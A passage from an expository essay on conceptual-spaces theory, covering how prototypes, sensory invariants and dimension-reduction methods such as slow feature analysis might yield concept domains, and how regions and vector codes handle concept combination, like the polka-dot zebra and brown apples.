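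Measures of this kind help explain where prototypes come from. A common method called k-means clustering starts with a few guessed prototypes, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each prototype to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. It alternates between the two rules from the fruit example, without using labels. Starting from guesses at (1,1), (7,1) and (4,7), the method sorts the nine fruits into A, B and C on the first pass, and the grouping doesn't change after that. Neither the categories nor the prototypes have to come first. But someone still has to choose the number of categories, and a poor starting guess can lead to a poor grouping. The colour study also took the number of categories as an input, so it did not test whether good design explains how many colour words a language has.

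Communication can produce the same kind of division. In a game that Jäger and van Rooij analysed, a sender sees a point in a space and picks one of a fixed number of words, and a receiver hears the word and guesses the point. The closer the guess, the better both do. The receiver's best guess for each word is a central point of the region where the sender uses it, and the sender's best word is the one whose guess lies nearest the point seen. When neither can improve, the words divide the space into Voronoi cells. This explains why speakers might come to share prototypes. But Voronoi cells are only guaranteed to be convex if the distance is Euclidean, as Hernández-Conde said of Jäger's other model, so the result doesn't independently support convexity.

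The game also has infinitely many solutions if the space is a perfectly round disc, because rotating any solution gives another. Douven and Gärdenfors reply that real colour space is lopsided, with bumps and hollows that make some divisions better than others. They accept that several divisions may be equally good, or nearly so, and use this to explain why languages differ. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a language that departs from the best division may still have a nearly optimal one. They also admit that most of their detailed evidence comes from colour.

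The account fits concepts that span several domains, such as "apple", less well. In *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, Corina Strößner notes that Jäger's evolutionary argument does not carry over easily to most nouns, and considers how probable different combinations of qualities are. Gärdenfors has since added coherence to his criteria, in *Natural Concepts and the Economics of Cognition and Communication*. Elsewhere he describes a concept as more coherent the more its domains vary together. "Bird" is coherent because wings, feathers, beaks and flight tend to occur together. Artefacts typically lack such clusters. Correlations between domains, which Bechberger and Kühnberger could not fit into convex regions, thus become part of what makes a concept natural.

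Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces: Naturalness or cognitive sparseness?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether convexity and cognitive economy are marks of naturalness. A concept can be easy to store and use without corresponding to a real division in the world. Douven and Gärdenfors would accept part of this, since they deny that the best-designed concepts reflect a fundamental blueprint of the physical or mental world. On their view, "green" is a better concept than "grue" for creatures with human eyes, memories and needs.

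## How sensory signals become dimensions and domains

The fruit-tasting robot got its two dimensions, sweetness and sourness, from whoever built its probe, but an infant has to get dimensions some other way. Gärdenfors acknowledged in 2018 that his earlier work had barely discussed where domains come from, and *From Sensations to Concepts* proposes two learning processes as an answer. In the first, the learner detects invariants in the sensory input, features that stay the same while the rest changes. This reduces the input to a few dimensions and sorts them into separate domains for space, objects and actions. In the second, the learner notices which properties vary together. Things that share many properties form clusters in the space, and these clusters determine the regions that serve as concepts.

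### Invariants

The idea of an invariant comes from James Gibson, a psychologist of perception, who defined it as a "non-change" that persists during change. Gärdenfors finds this definition too vague to identify any particular invariant, so he relies on well-known ones, some from physics and some from studies of children. Gibson thought that invariants exist in the light reaching the eye and that perceivers pick them up, but Gärdenfors (2020), in *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances*, argues that the brain constructs them, and only those that mattered for survival.

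Size is a simple example. An apple 8 centimetres wide fills about 9 degrees of the visual field at half a metre and about half that at one metre. The angle and the distance both change, but their product stays nearly constant and corresponds to the apple's size. A learner can therefore track one steady number instead of two changing ones. Someone who already knows the size can use the angle to judge the distance.

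Gärdenfors uses the word "fungible" (replaceable by an equivalent) to explain why the invariants fall into separate domains. A passenger seat is the same place whoever sits in it, so objects are fungible with respect to places. An apple is the same object in a bowl or in a hand, so places are fungible with respect to objects. Walking is the same action whoever does it and wherever they do it.

| Domain | What stays constant | What can change meanwhile | What remains to describe |
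|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Distances between places | Where the perceiver stands and looks, and which objects are present | Three coordinates |
| Objects | Distances between parts, size, relations among colours | Location, viewing angle, lighting | Shape, size, colour, weight and other qualities |
| Actions | The pattern of forces | Who acts, where, and what they look like | Forces on the parts of the body over time |

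Gärdenfors suggests that separable domains could be redefined as domains whose sets of invariants do not overlap. Unlike the reaction-time tests, this definition can be used only after someone has identified the invariants.

### Space

When an infant turns her head, the image sweeps across her retinas, but the room she perceives stays still. Gärdenfors calls her representation of the room egocentric because it is centred on her body. It doesn't depend on where her eyes and head point, which makes it useful for reaching, since turning her head doesn't change what is within her grasp. She builds it in her first months by coordinating sight, hearing and touch with her own movements. Later she acquires an allocentric representation, which doesn't depend on where her body is either, and which people use to give road directions. Many languages have words for both, such as "left" and "right" for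 the egocentric representation and "west" and "east" for the allocentric one.

The geometry follows from what movement leaves unchanged. When a person turns and walks, every point $x$ of the surroundings moves relative to the person to $Rx+t$, where $R$ is a rotation and $t$ a shift. The distance between two points is then

$$|(Rx+t)-(Ry+t)|=|R(x-y)|=|x-y|$$

A learner who keeps only what all such movements leave unchanged therefore keeps the distances of ordinary three-dimensional space. Gärdenfors adds that people move mostly in the two horizontal dimensions and perceive the vertical dimension as somewhat flattened, so perceived space differs slightly from ordinary space.

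This derivation assumes three-dimensional rotations. It explains why three-dimensional space is a good representation for a moving creature, but not how an infant who has only changing images could arrive at it. Terekhov and O'Regan (2019), in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, address this harder problem with a simulated agent that is confined to a line and starts with no knowledge of space. A muscle slides the agent's two light sensors back and forth, and the agent receives a reading $p$ of how far the muscle is stretched. This reading is a badly distorted measure of position, so equal steps in $p$ are not equal distances.

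The agent scans a row of lights and stores what its sensors report at each value of $p$. The simulation then shifts the agent by a random amount, and the agent scans again. Some of the old sensor values turn up at a new stretch reading $p'$, and the agent records the match as a function, $p'=\varphi(p)$. For a shift of a given size the function is the same whatever lights happen to be there. After 191 rounds the agent has a collection of these functions, and it can measure how far apart two readings are by the shift that carries one to the other:

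$$\mu(p_1,p_2)=\max_p|p-\varphi(p)|,\quad\text{where }\varphi(p_1)=p_2$$

When Terekhov and O'Regan applied multidimensional scaling to these distances, the result closely matched the sensors' true positions. The agent recovered the geometry of its world from regularities in how its input changed. However, they describe the algorithm as ad hoc. It includes an instruction to look for exactly the right kind of coincidence, and it covers only one dimension.

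### Objects

In a rigid object, the distances between parts stay constant as it moves. In an animal, distances stay constant within each part, such as the upper leg, and the parts stay joined at the same points. A lump of dough keeps no fixed distances, but its shape changes continuously, and if you pull one end, the rest follows. Clouds, flames and shadows barely meet these last conditions, and Gärdenfors concludes that being an object is a matter of degree.

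Colour needs more care because the light an object reflects depends on the lighting. The relations between the object's colours are more stable. If a pale patch on an apple reflects 60 units of light and a dark patch reflects 20, halving the brightness of the lighting reduces these to 30 and 10, but the ratio is still 3.

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues characterised infants' idea of an object differently, by four constraints: objects move along continuous paths, do not pass through each other, fall if nothing supports them, and do not change their motion abruptly. Gärdenfors counters that falling and inertia concern how objects behave rather than what makes them objects, and that any animal can change its motion abruptly. He is also surprised that the list omits shape, since children rely heavily on shape when they learn categories. He thinks the constraints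 that define objects follow from invariants, but concedes that he cannot fill in the details.

### Actions and the point-light films

The evidence for a separate domain of actions begins with the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson. He attached small lights to the joints of actors dressed in black and filmed them in a black room as they walked, ran and danced. The films showed only about a dozen moving dots, yet viewers saw a person walking or dancing. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* reports that viewers needed about 200 milliseconds and recognised nothing in single frames. Since the dots don't show the surface of the body, the information must lie in the movement.

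Gärdenfors thinks people extract the forces behind such movements. He draws on the psychologist Sverker Runeson, who argued that viewers can see how heavy an object is from the way someone handles it. A body's acceleration depends on the forces on it, so movements carry information about forces. Gärdenfors represents an action as a pattern of force vectors, one or more for each moving part of the body, and leaves the actor out. In this representation, walking is close to running and far from waving. The pattern does not capture everything people mean by an action, since a blink and a wink can involve the same eyelid movement with different intentions.

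Giese and Lappe tested a space of this kind by blending films of walking, running, limping and marching. Viewers' categories had prototypes and formed convex regions among the blends. This supports a geometry of actions, but the researchers blended the positions of dots, so it doesn't show that people represent forces rather than movements. *Adults with autism are less proficient in identifying biological motion actions* cites experiments in which viewers recognised an actor's gender, emotional state and even identity from point-light films. A learner has to ignore this information to see that two people are doing the same thing. Gärdenfors acknowledges that researchers still need to work out the precise structure of the action space.

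### From covariation to concepts

Once the domains exist, the learner can look for properties that go together, as wings, feathers and flight do in birds. Work by the psychologist Dorrit Billman and her colleagues suggests that people notice such bundles easily, although they are poor at detecting an isolated correlation. According to Billman and Knutson, a bundle is easier to notice if flying predicts other properties, such as feathers, as well as wings, and if other ways of moving, such as swimming, also predict properties.

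Billman also described a search method she called focused sampling. A learner who has found that two properties go together pays more attention to things that have both, and so finds a third property sooner. This matters because nobody can check every pair of properties across every object.

Clusters exist at several levels. Scotch terriers form a cluster inside the cluster of dogs, which lies inside the cluster of mammals. Gärdenfors adopts the philosopher Nina Poth's principle that a learner should choose the smallest cluster containing all the examples. A child who hears "dog" applied to a cocker spaniel, a terrier and a German shepherd will take the word to mean dogs in general, but a child who has met only cocker spaniels will take it to mean cocker spaniels.

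### An apple in several senses

Gärdenfors mostly uses birds as examples, but an apple shows how the two processes would work together. As a child turns the apple in her hand, its outline changes, but she can perceive its shape because the distances between stalk, base and sides stay the same. The relations between its colours also stay the same under a different lamp. Its weight is constant even though the strain in her arm varies with how she lifts it. A larger bite may taste stronger without changing the balance of sweet and sour. The crunch is quieter from across the room, but its mix of high and low frequencies is still recognisable.

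The child then finds that certain shapes, weights, tastes and crunches keep turning up together. They form a cluster, and the cluster marks out a region in each domain. Within it she can also learn how the domains are related. Suppose she has eaten four apples and their redness and sweetness, each on a scale from 0 to 10, were (2,3), (4,5), (6,5) and (8,7). The averages are both 5, and the straight line that best fits the four points is

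$$\text{sweetness}=5+0.6\,(\text{redness}-5)$$

An apple with a redness of 7 should therefore have a sweetness of about 6.2, and the child can expect this before she bites. She could not predict this from the separate ranges, 2 to 8 for redness and 3 to 7 for sweetness. The line applies only to apples. It would wrongly predict a sweetness of 7.4 for a tomato with a redness of 9, so she has to recognise the fruit from its shape, weight or smell before she can use the right correlation.

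The senses share the domain of space. The apple's redness and crunch remain in separate domains, connected by a correlation, but the place where the child sees the apple and the place from which she hears the crunch are points in one space. Gärdenfors calls this space amodal because it belongs to no particular sense. By coordinating hearing with sight, an infant extends it beyond what she can see and can turn towards a sound behind her. Terekhov and O'Regan note that no sense organ measures space directly. In their account, space consists of laws about how sensory input changes, and these laws can hold for input from any sense. A shared space would also help the child connect the apple's colour with its crunch, since a colour and a sound that come from the same place probably belong to the same thing.

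A young child may not yet have separate domains of colour or size for these correlations to connect. Gärdenfors cites evidence from the psychologist Linda Smith and others that children first judge things by overall similarity and only later by single dimensions. Three- and four-year-olds confuse "big" with "bright" and "small" with "dim". Children under five choose the glass with the highest level of lemonade, even if it is very narrow, because they have not separated volume from height. On this account, a child has a rough region for "apple" before she has one for "red".

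That order would explain why children usually learn nouns before adjectives, even though a noun's meaning involves more domains than an adjective's. Apples resemble one another in many ways and so form a tight cluster. A brown shoe, a brown cow and a brown log seem to have little in common to a child who can't yet attend to colour alone. Two-year-olds do learn new adjectives quickly when they hear them with a familiar noun. Gärdenfors explains that it is easier to pick out brown shoes among shoes than brown things among all objects.

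### Procedures for reducing dimensions

Engineers have several methods for reducing many numbers to a few. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Applied to the four apples, it finds one direction, roughly "ripeness", that accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation in redness and sweetness. This is an efficient summary, but it merges colour and taste, which the theory puts in separate domains. The method also picks out whatever varies most, which in a camera image may be the lighting. Multidimensional scaling has a different drawback as a model of infants, because it must start from a table of similarities.

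The Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen developed the self-organising map, a grid of units that each store a list of numbers. For every input, the unit with the closest list moves its numbers a little towards the input, and so do its neighbours on the grid. Gradually, neighbouring units come to respond to similar inputs, and the grid becomes a low-dimensional map of the data. Gärdenfors discussed such maps in 1997 as a way of getting from receptors to the conceptual level. His complaint that a network's makers may not know what it represents also applies to these maps.

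Slow feature analysis is closer to the idea of an invariant because it uses time. The readings of single receptors change from moment to moment, while the things a creature cares about, such as which object is in front of it, change more slowly. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, introduced a method that looks for functions of the input whose output $y$ changes as slowly as possible. It minimises the average squared rate of change,

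$$\Delta(y)=\langle\dot y^2\rangle,\quad\text{with }\langle y\rangle=0\text{ and }\langle y^2\rangle=1$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. The condition $\langle y^2\rangle=1$ rules out the useless solution of an output that never changes. Each further output must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so that it carries new information.

If one receptor's reading combines a slow signal with a rapid flicker and another's contains only the flicker, subtracting the second reading from the first gives the slow signal at every instant. After training, the method can therefore extract the slow signal from a single snapshot, without smoothing readings over time.

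Wiskott and Sejnowski tested the method on an eight-layer network with a one-dimensional "retina" of 65 units. The network learned to respond to a pattern wherever it appeared after training on patterns that moved, and it learned to ignore size after training on patterns that grew and shrank. Ten or twenty training patterns were enough for it to handle new ones well, but it did worse when learning several invariances at once. Gärdenfors reports that the network represented what an object was and where it was in separate components, and he takes this as indirect support for separate domains of space and objects.

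Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, applied the method to a simulated rat in a virtual room. Each view consisted of 38,400 numbers, but only three things changed, the rat's two coordinates and its head direction. The slowest outputs encoded the rat's position regardless of head direction when it turned quickly relative to its walking speed, and its head direction regardless of position when it turned slowly. When a simulated animal kept its gaze on one spot on the wall for a while as it moved, they encoded that spot. A final step made each output respond to a single place, direction or view, much like certain brain cells.

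The method and the room were the same each time, so the learner's movements determined what it learned to ignore. This fits Gärdenfors' emphasis on interaction with the world. Exposure to a three-dimensional room therefore does not by itself determine which dimensions emerge. *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (2024) compared the method with principal component analysis in simulated mazes. Both recovered some information about location, but principal component analysis did so in only a few of its dimensions and with much more noise.

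Objects are a harder test because the learner has to separate more properties. Franzius, Wilbert and Wiskott (2008), in *Invariant Object Recognition with Slow Feature Analysis*, trained a similar network on moving, rotating images of five objects and tested it on those and five new ones. When the objects were clusters of textured spheres, the network's outputs gave position to within about 5 per cent of the range for familiar objects and 7 per cent for new ones, compared with about 29 per cent for guessing. The outputs also gave rotation to within about 15 degrees, and simple classifiers identified the object from them about 96 per cent of the time.

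But position, angle and identity tend to be mixed together in the outputs when they change at similar speeds. The researchers recovered position and angle by fitting the outputs to values they already knew, with a separate angle fit for each object. The network had made the information easy to extract, but the researchers did the final separation, knowing which dimensions they wanted. Each image also contained only one object, on a plain background.

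### Learned or innate

Spelke and her fellow developmental psychologist Susan Carey hold that infants have innate systems of "core knowledge" for objects, actions, space and number. Gärdenfors accepts most of the list but thinks infants learn the domains. He is convinced by Carey's arguments against the older empiricist accounts of Jean Piaget and Quine, and presents his own as a new kind of empiricist account. Carey allowed in passing that someone might develop an empiricist model using artificial networks.

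He supports his view with evidence from vision. People who have just regained their sight often have trouble perceiving depth, and people with new glasses need time before they can walk down stairs safely. Someone who wears goggles that turn the visual field upside down sees the world normally again after a few weeks. These cases show that perception depends on experience and can adjust to new conditions. The glasses and goggles are weaker evidence about where perceptual abilities come from, because an adult could also readjust an innate system.

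Point-light films provide some of the evidence on the other side. *I like the way you move* describes experiments in which newly hatched chicks and three-day-old babies preferred to look at biological motion. Even chicks reared in the dark turn towards a point-light hen, so they can't have learned the preference by watching hens. The results for babies are less consistent. Earlier studies found a preference for point-light walkers at three and five months but not at two, and four-day-olds shown a single dot looked longer at non-biological motion.

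The interpretation of a preference also depends on the comparison. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* describes the usual control, a scrambled walker in which every dot keeps its own path but starts in a random position. A baby who prefers the intact walker to the scrambled one must be responding to the arrangement of the dots. But this preference does not show that the baby has a domain in which walking lies near running.

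Gärdenfors concedes a lot to the nativists, and says his account has a nativist element. He writes that infants are not blank slates and that evolution has prepared the brain to pick up the most relevant invariants, partly by laying down separate pathways for space, objects and actions. It is still disputed whether evolution supplies the domains themselves or only a brain that readily learns them. The age at which an ability appears can't settle this, because Carey counts abilities that mature after birth as innate, while Gärdenfors can explain early ones by preparation and fast learning. The fact that all humans have these domains doesn't help much either, since every infant grows up among solid objects and moving bodies. Better evidence would come from changing what a young creature experiences and seeing whether its domains change too, as they did for the simulated rat.

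Number is a clearer disagreement. Gärdenfors does not consider it a primary domain, because exact numbers are a cultural invention that some societies lack, although animals can estimate amounts. He still thinks invariants define it. In *Invariances and the Number Concept*, Quinon and Gärdenfors (2026) propose two invariants. The number of things in a collection stays the same when someone rearranges them or swaps any of them for something else. If an apple replaces one of five oranges, there are no longer five oranges, but there are still five things.

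### How a learner finds the right invariants

Gärdenfors calls his proposal a "research program" and says that nobody yet knows how the brain picks up the relevant invariants. In 2020 he described this as the most pressing question his analysis raises for neuroscience. The question is difficult because sensory input contains far too many regularities. When a lamp dims, the ratio of the light reflected from any two patches of an apple's skin stays constant, and so does every quantity calculated from such ratios, but hardly any of these would make a useful dimension.

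Gärdenfors answers that evolution selected the invariants that matter for what an organism does. This may well be true, but it explains why successful creatures have useful dimensions, not how an infant's brain finds them. Slowness is a definite criterion that a machine can apply, though its results depend on how the learner moves, and it can leave several dimensions mixed together. Gärdenfors discusses what stays constant in space, shape, size and colour, but offers nothing comparable for taste or smell, so the robot's builder still has to supply the dimensions of sweetness and sourness. He describes the invariants in much more detail than Harnad did, but he too points to neural networks for working examples of how to detect them.

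## The case for a shared format, and the problem of combining concepts

A robot that has placed an apple in a conceptual space still needs other kinds of representation. It might use a neural network to find the apple in a camera image, stored facts to work out that apples are edible, and a map to plan the path of its arm. Existing cognitive architectures, which are general designs for an artificial mind, represent knowledge in different ways. SOAR uses symbols, LEABRA uses neural networks, and CLARION uses both.

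*Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) argues that no single kind of representation accounts for all of cognition, and that hybrid systems usually combine different kinds ad hoc. It proposes conceptual spaces as a "lingua franca" for connecting them. A symbolic system could use the geometry to combine concepts that have prototypes, and an engineer could use it to interpret a neural network. Conceptual spaces could also supply the general theory that diagrams and other picture-like representations lack.

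### The polka-dot zebra

In a symbolic system, the meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Prototypes don't seem to combine this way. The standard example is "pet fish". Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes a guppy as a good match for the prototype of a pet fish but not much like typical pets, such as cats and dogs, or typical fish, such as cod and trout.

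In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith turned this observation into an argument against fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. It seems natural to use these degrees for typicality, so that "this is a bird" is truer of a robin than of a penguin. Lieto and colleagues restate the argument with a zebra called Pina, who has polka dots. Pina is an excellent polka-dot zebra, say to degree 0.97, but a poor zebra, say to degree 0.2. A polka-dot zebra is something that is a zebra and has polka dots, and the usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two values. Pina therefore can't score more than 0.2 as a polka-dot zebra. A different rule wouldn't help, because in any logic with ordered truth values a conjunction is never truer than either of its parts:

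$$\mathrm{val}(A\wedge B)\le \mathrm{val}(A)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{val}(A\wedge B)\le \mathrm{val}(B)$$

Osherson and Smith's original argument relied on their own intuitions, so Smith and Osherson (1982) tested it on other people in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*. They showed 48 pictures to three groups of 20 subjects, who rated on a ten-point scale how good an example of a concept each picture was. One group rated the pictures against an adjective such as "brown", another against a noun such as "apple", and the third against the combination, such as "brown apple". The table gives the average ratings for pictures that had the property in question.

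| Type of combination | Adjective alone | Noun alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective says little about the noun (unsliced apple) | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Adjective counts in favour of the noun (red apple) | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Adjective counts against the noun (brown apple) | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The lower value is a bad prediction in every row, and it is worst for brown apples, where it is off by almost five points. Multiplying the two degrees gives even lower predictions, and averaging them also fails. Taking the higher value works fairly well in the first two rows but not for brown apples, and it would leave no obvious rule for "or".

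These results count against fuzzy logic only if typicality is a degree of truth. Hampton and Jönsson point out in *Typicality and Compositionality* that robins and ostriches are both indisputably birds, though robins are more typical ones. Similarly, a brown apple is fully an apple and fully brown, so "this is a brown apple" is completely true and breaks no law of logic. We can therefore use logic to identify brown apples, but not to work out which of them are good examples, which a system that uses prototypes needs to do.

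### Overlapping regions

Lieto and colleagues address this problem by treating a concept as a convex region in a geometric space. How typical a thing is of the concept then depends on how close it is to the region's centre, and the conjunction of two concepts is the overlap of their regions.

Suppose, for example, that a single axis of patterns runs from clean stripes at 0 to clean dots at 1. "Zebra" covers 0 to 0.6, with its centre at 0.3, and "dotted thing" covers 0.5 to 1, with its centre at 0.75. Their overlap, "polka-dot zebra", runs from 0.5 to 0.6, with its centre at 0.55. If Pina is at 0.55, she is 0.25 from the centre of "zebra", 0.2 from the centre of "dotted thing", and at the centre of "polka-dot zebra". With $c=6.4$, the exponential similarity formula gives her typicalities of 0.20, 0.28 and 1 respectively.

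Pina can be a better example of a polka-dot zebra than of a zebra because the overlap between the two regions has its own centre. Membership still follows logic, since every point in the overlap lies in both regions. The combination's region depends only on the regions for its parts, but its typicality values can't be worked out from the parts' typicality values alone. This answers the objection that no compositional system could produce a typicality pattern like Pina's.

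But it doesn't explain which polka-dot zebras people find typical. On this axis, the best example has a pattern about halfway between stripes and dots, whereas most people would presumably choose a zebra with clear dots all over. That animal is at 1, outside the zebra region. Ordinary zebras raise the same problem. The centre of their region is at 0.3, though a typical zebra has clean stripes and belongs at 0. We could instead define the prototype as the average of the zebras a learner has met, which would be close to 0. But then the prototype isn't the centre of the region, and we have no reason to expect the centre of the overlap to be the prototype of polka-dot zebras.

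The method also works only if the regions overlap. If "zebra" stopped at 0.4, the overlap would be empty and there could be no polka-dot zebras. This can easily happen with realistic numbers. In Bolt and colleagues' example regions for foods, brown has a brightness between 0.2 and 0.4 and apples have a brightness between 0.5 and 1, so no apple can be brown. Yet Smith and Osherson's subjects rated pictures of brown apples as very good brown apples. A modeller could widen the apple region to include brown, but people can also imagine blue and silver apples, and a region wide enough for all of these would give no information about the colour of apples.

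### Replacing a value

Another method replaces the noun's value in one domain with the modifier's. The prototype of a "brown apple" is then the apple prototype with its colour changed to a typical brown and its shape, size and taste kept. Gärdenfors proposed a rule of this kind in his 2000 book. It works when the regions don't overlap, and under it the best polka-dot zebra has clean dots. It also fits the ratings for brown apples, because a picture of a brown apple is close to the new prototype and far from the original apple prototype.

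The meaning of the modifier may have to adapt to the noun first. Bolt and colleagues measure texture from 0 for liquid to 1 for solid, and define "soft" as at most 0.35 for bananas and at most 0.6 for apples, so a texture of 0.5 is soft for an apple but not for a banana. Gärdenfors treats "white wine" similarly, fitting the colour words into the narrower range of colours that wine has.

Unlike overlap, replacement doesn't guarantee that the combination belongs to the noun's category. If the new colour lies outside the apple region, the geometry no longer implies that a brown apple is an apple. This is correct for some phrases, since a stone lion isn't a lion and a fake gun isn't a gun. But the rule treats "brown apple" and "stone lion" alike, so the system needs further knowledge to tell which combinations stay in the category.

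"Pet fish" is harder to derive because "pet" doesn't belong to one domain. A typical pet fish is small and orange. Typical pets are warm and furry, so if "pet" replaced the fish's value in every domain where pets have a typical one, the result would be a warm, furry fish. If "pet" changed only where the fish lives and who looks after it, the result would be a grey, cod-sized fish kept in a home. People may know what pet fish look like because they have seen goldfish, or they may reason that a fish in a tank has to be small and that its owner probably wants a pretty one. A conceptual space can store the resulting prototype, and the averaging rule can produce it from examples, but "pet" and "fish" alone don't determine it.

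Lieto and colleagues conclude from the zebra example that composition and some forms of typicality need rather different kinds of representation, and that an architecture should presumably assign them to different components. This is sensible, but it fits a division of labour better than a common language.

### Networks read as prototypes

The geometric reading of neural networks is easiest for networks made of radial basis units. Each unit stores a point $p$ and responds most strongly when the input $x$ is at that point:

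$$a=e^{-|x-p|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the response fades with distance. We can read $p$ as a prototype and the unit's activity as the input's similarity to it. Christian Balkenius, a cognitive scientist at Lund, proposed that a set of such units corresponds to a space of integral dimensions, and several sets to several domains.

Lieto and colleagues combine this with Shimon Edelman's suggestion to represent an object by its similarities to a handful of stored prototypes. Their example is the Chimera, which they describe as a lion with a goat's head. If the prototypes for lion and goat are 2 apart and $2\sigma^2=1$, a typical lion gives the lion unit an activity of 1 and the goat unit 0.02. A Chimera halfway between the two prototypes gives both units 0.37. The two activities show that the animal resembles a lion and a goat equally, which a bare label would not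 show. They don't show which part comes from which animal, and a goat with a lion's head could produce the same pair of numbers.

This interpretation works because the unit is built to compute distance to a stored point. In most networks, the hidden units (those between input and output) compute weighted sums and have no stored point to serve as a prototype. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge that hidden layers are usually hard to interpret, and recommend conceptual spaces as a way to design more transparent networks. They don't compare a network designed this way with an ordinary one, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, the design loses. Whether ordinary networks develop such spaces through training is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

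### The round table

Picture-like representations include diagrams, mental images and what the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird called mental models. On his account, a person who reasons about a situation builds a small model of it and inspects that, without applying logical rules. His round-table example shows why this might be easier. Usually, if B is to the right of A and C is to the right of B, then C is to the right of A. But if the three sit at a small round table, A and C may be directly opposite each other.

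Lieto and colleagues say that a symbolic system would need a huge number of complicated assertions to deal with such cases. A geometric system can give each person an angle. One person is then to the right of another if the anticlockwise angle from the second to the first, seen from above, is more than 0 and less than 180 degrees. With A at 0, B at 90 and C at 180, B is to the right of A and C is to the right of B, but C is not to the right of A. By the same rule, at a larger table with a guest every 10 degrees, the next 17 people anticlockwise from any guest are to that guest's right, but the eighteenth is not.

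A symbolic program could also store that rule as a formula, so the contrast with symbols is less sharp than the example suggests. Most of the rule's advantage comes from using the angle, and a program that lacks it does need many special cases. The example also concerns ordinary space, where similarity and typicality play no part. It confirms that coordinates are useful but doesn't test the idea that concepts are regions.

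The geometry can also help a system keep track of an object. As an apple rolls and ripens, its position and colour change, and the point that represents it moves along a path. If the apple disappears behind a bowl, the system can extend the path to predict where and in what condition it will reappear. When something emerges, the system can check whether a smooth path connects the two sightings. This method relies on gradual change, and would fail if someone swapped the apple for a similar one behind the bowl.

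The case for conceptual spaces in particular relies heavily on diagrams. Lieto and colleagues grant in a footnote that hybrids such as ACT-R, which combines symbols with network-like activation, can play an equivalent role in reconciling composition with typicality. They claim that conceptual spaces have the further advantage of representing diagrams in the same format, whereas such hybrids often connect a separate diagram system. But they say only that the geometry "could" encompass most existing diagrams, and their support consists of the examples of the round table and the moving objects. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017) note in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* that SOAR has its own visual imagery module.

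### What regions represent poorly

A common language for an architecture would also have to express what logical formulas express. Conjunction is easy, because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex. Negation is harder. "Lukewarm" covers a stretch of the temperature scale, so "not lukewarm" covers everything colder and everything hotter, which together are not convex. Gärdenfors could reply that this explains why no ordinary adjective means "not lukewarm". But a robot that learns that the soup is not lukewarm still has to store that fact. It could store the lukewarm region with a mark for "outside", but the mark would be a symbol added to the geometry.

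"Or" has a similar problem. To make "green or orange" convex, a system has to fill the gap between the two colours, which adds yellow. Every yellow thing then counts as "green or orange", when logically none should.

Containment between regions can express some statements with "all", such as "all apples are edible". But "most of the apples in this bowl are bruised" concerns a particular collection and requires counting. "Every child ate an apple" combines two quantifiers and connects each child with an apple. The regions for "child", "apple" and "eat" don't contain this pattern, so a system has to record it in some other way.

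Relations raise a more basic difficulty, because a point describes one thing. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" involve the same dog, cat and chasing, so a separate point for each would not show who chased whom. One solution is a larger space with a place for each participant. Bolt and colleagues represent a transitive verb as a region in a space that combines a subject, an event and an object, and they use the grammar of a sentence to determine which noun fills which place. In their example, events are positive or negative and surprising or unsurprising. They get a negative and surprising event for "beer tastes sweet", and green bananas for "fruit which tastes bitter".

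Their definition of "taste", though, breaks the convexity condition that their theory requires. It pairs bitter green bananas with a negative, unsurprising event and sweet ones with a positive, surprising event. A convex region must also contain mixtures of these pairs. Their rule for mixing events takes the higher value on each scale, so a mixture that is three parts bitter and one part sweet comes with the positive, surprising event. Its taste is still bitter, but the definition pairs bitter green bananas only with the negative event. Adding the missing mixtures would restore convexity, but it would also pair some bitter green bananas with a positive, surprising event.

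Nested sentences are also hard to represent. The model can handle a clause such as "which tastes bitter" because the result is still a region of fruits. But "Mary thinks that John thinks the apple is rotten" needs room for one thought inside another, and the example's space of events has only four points. A larger space would help, but sentences can always nest one level deeper. The model of Bolt and colleagues also leaves out distance, so the system with the most developed grammar can't represent a robin as a more typical bird than an ostrich.

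*Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) describes composition in conceptual spaces as only partly formalised, mainly for actions and events. It argues that combining meanings depends on the algebra of a vector space (the operations that combine vectors), not only on distances.

### High-dimensional vector codes

The main rival for a common format is the vector-symbolic architecture, which starts from the algebra. It represents each symbol as a long list of random numbers. For example, "lion" might be a list of 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1. Two random lists of this length are almost certain to be nearly unrelated, so the system can have far more symbols than a list has entries. To bind two symbols, it multiplies their lists entry by entry, which gives a new list that resembles neither. Multiplying the new list by either original recovers the other, because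 every entry times itself is 1. To hold several bound pairs at once, the system adds their lists.

The Chimera with a goat's head and a lion's body then becomes

$$s=\text{HEAD}\otimes\text{GOAT}+\text{BODY}\otimes\text{LION}$$

Multiplying $s$ by HEAD answers the question of what kind of head it has:

$$\text{HEAD}\otimes s=\text{GOAT}+\text{HEAD}\otimes\text{BODY}\otimes\text{LION}$$

The last term resembles no stored symbol and acts as noise. A "clean-up memory" compares the result with all the known symbols and returns the closest, GOAT. A lion's head on a goat's body has a different code, so this format keeps the information that the radial basis units lost. The code $s$ is also no longer than the code for a single symbol, so the system can bind it into a larger structure, and that structure into another.

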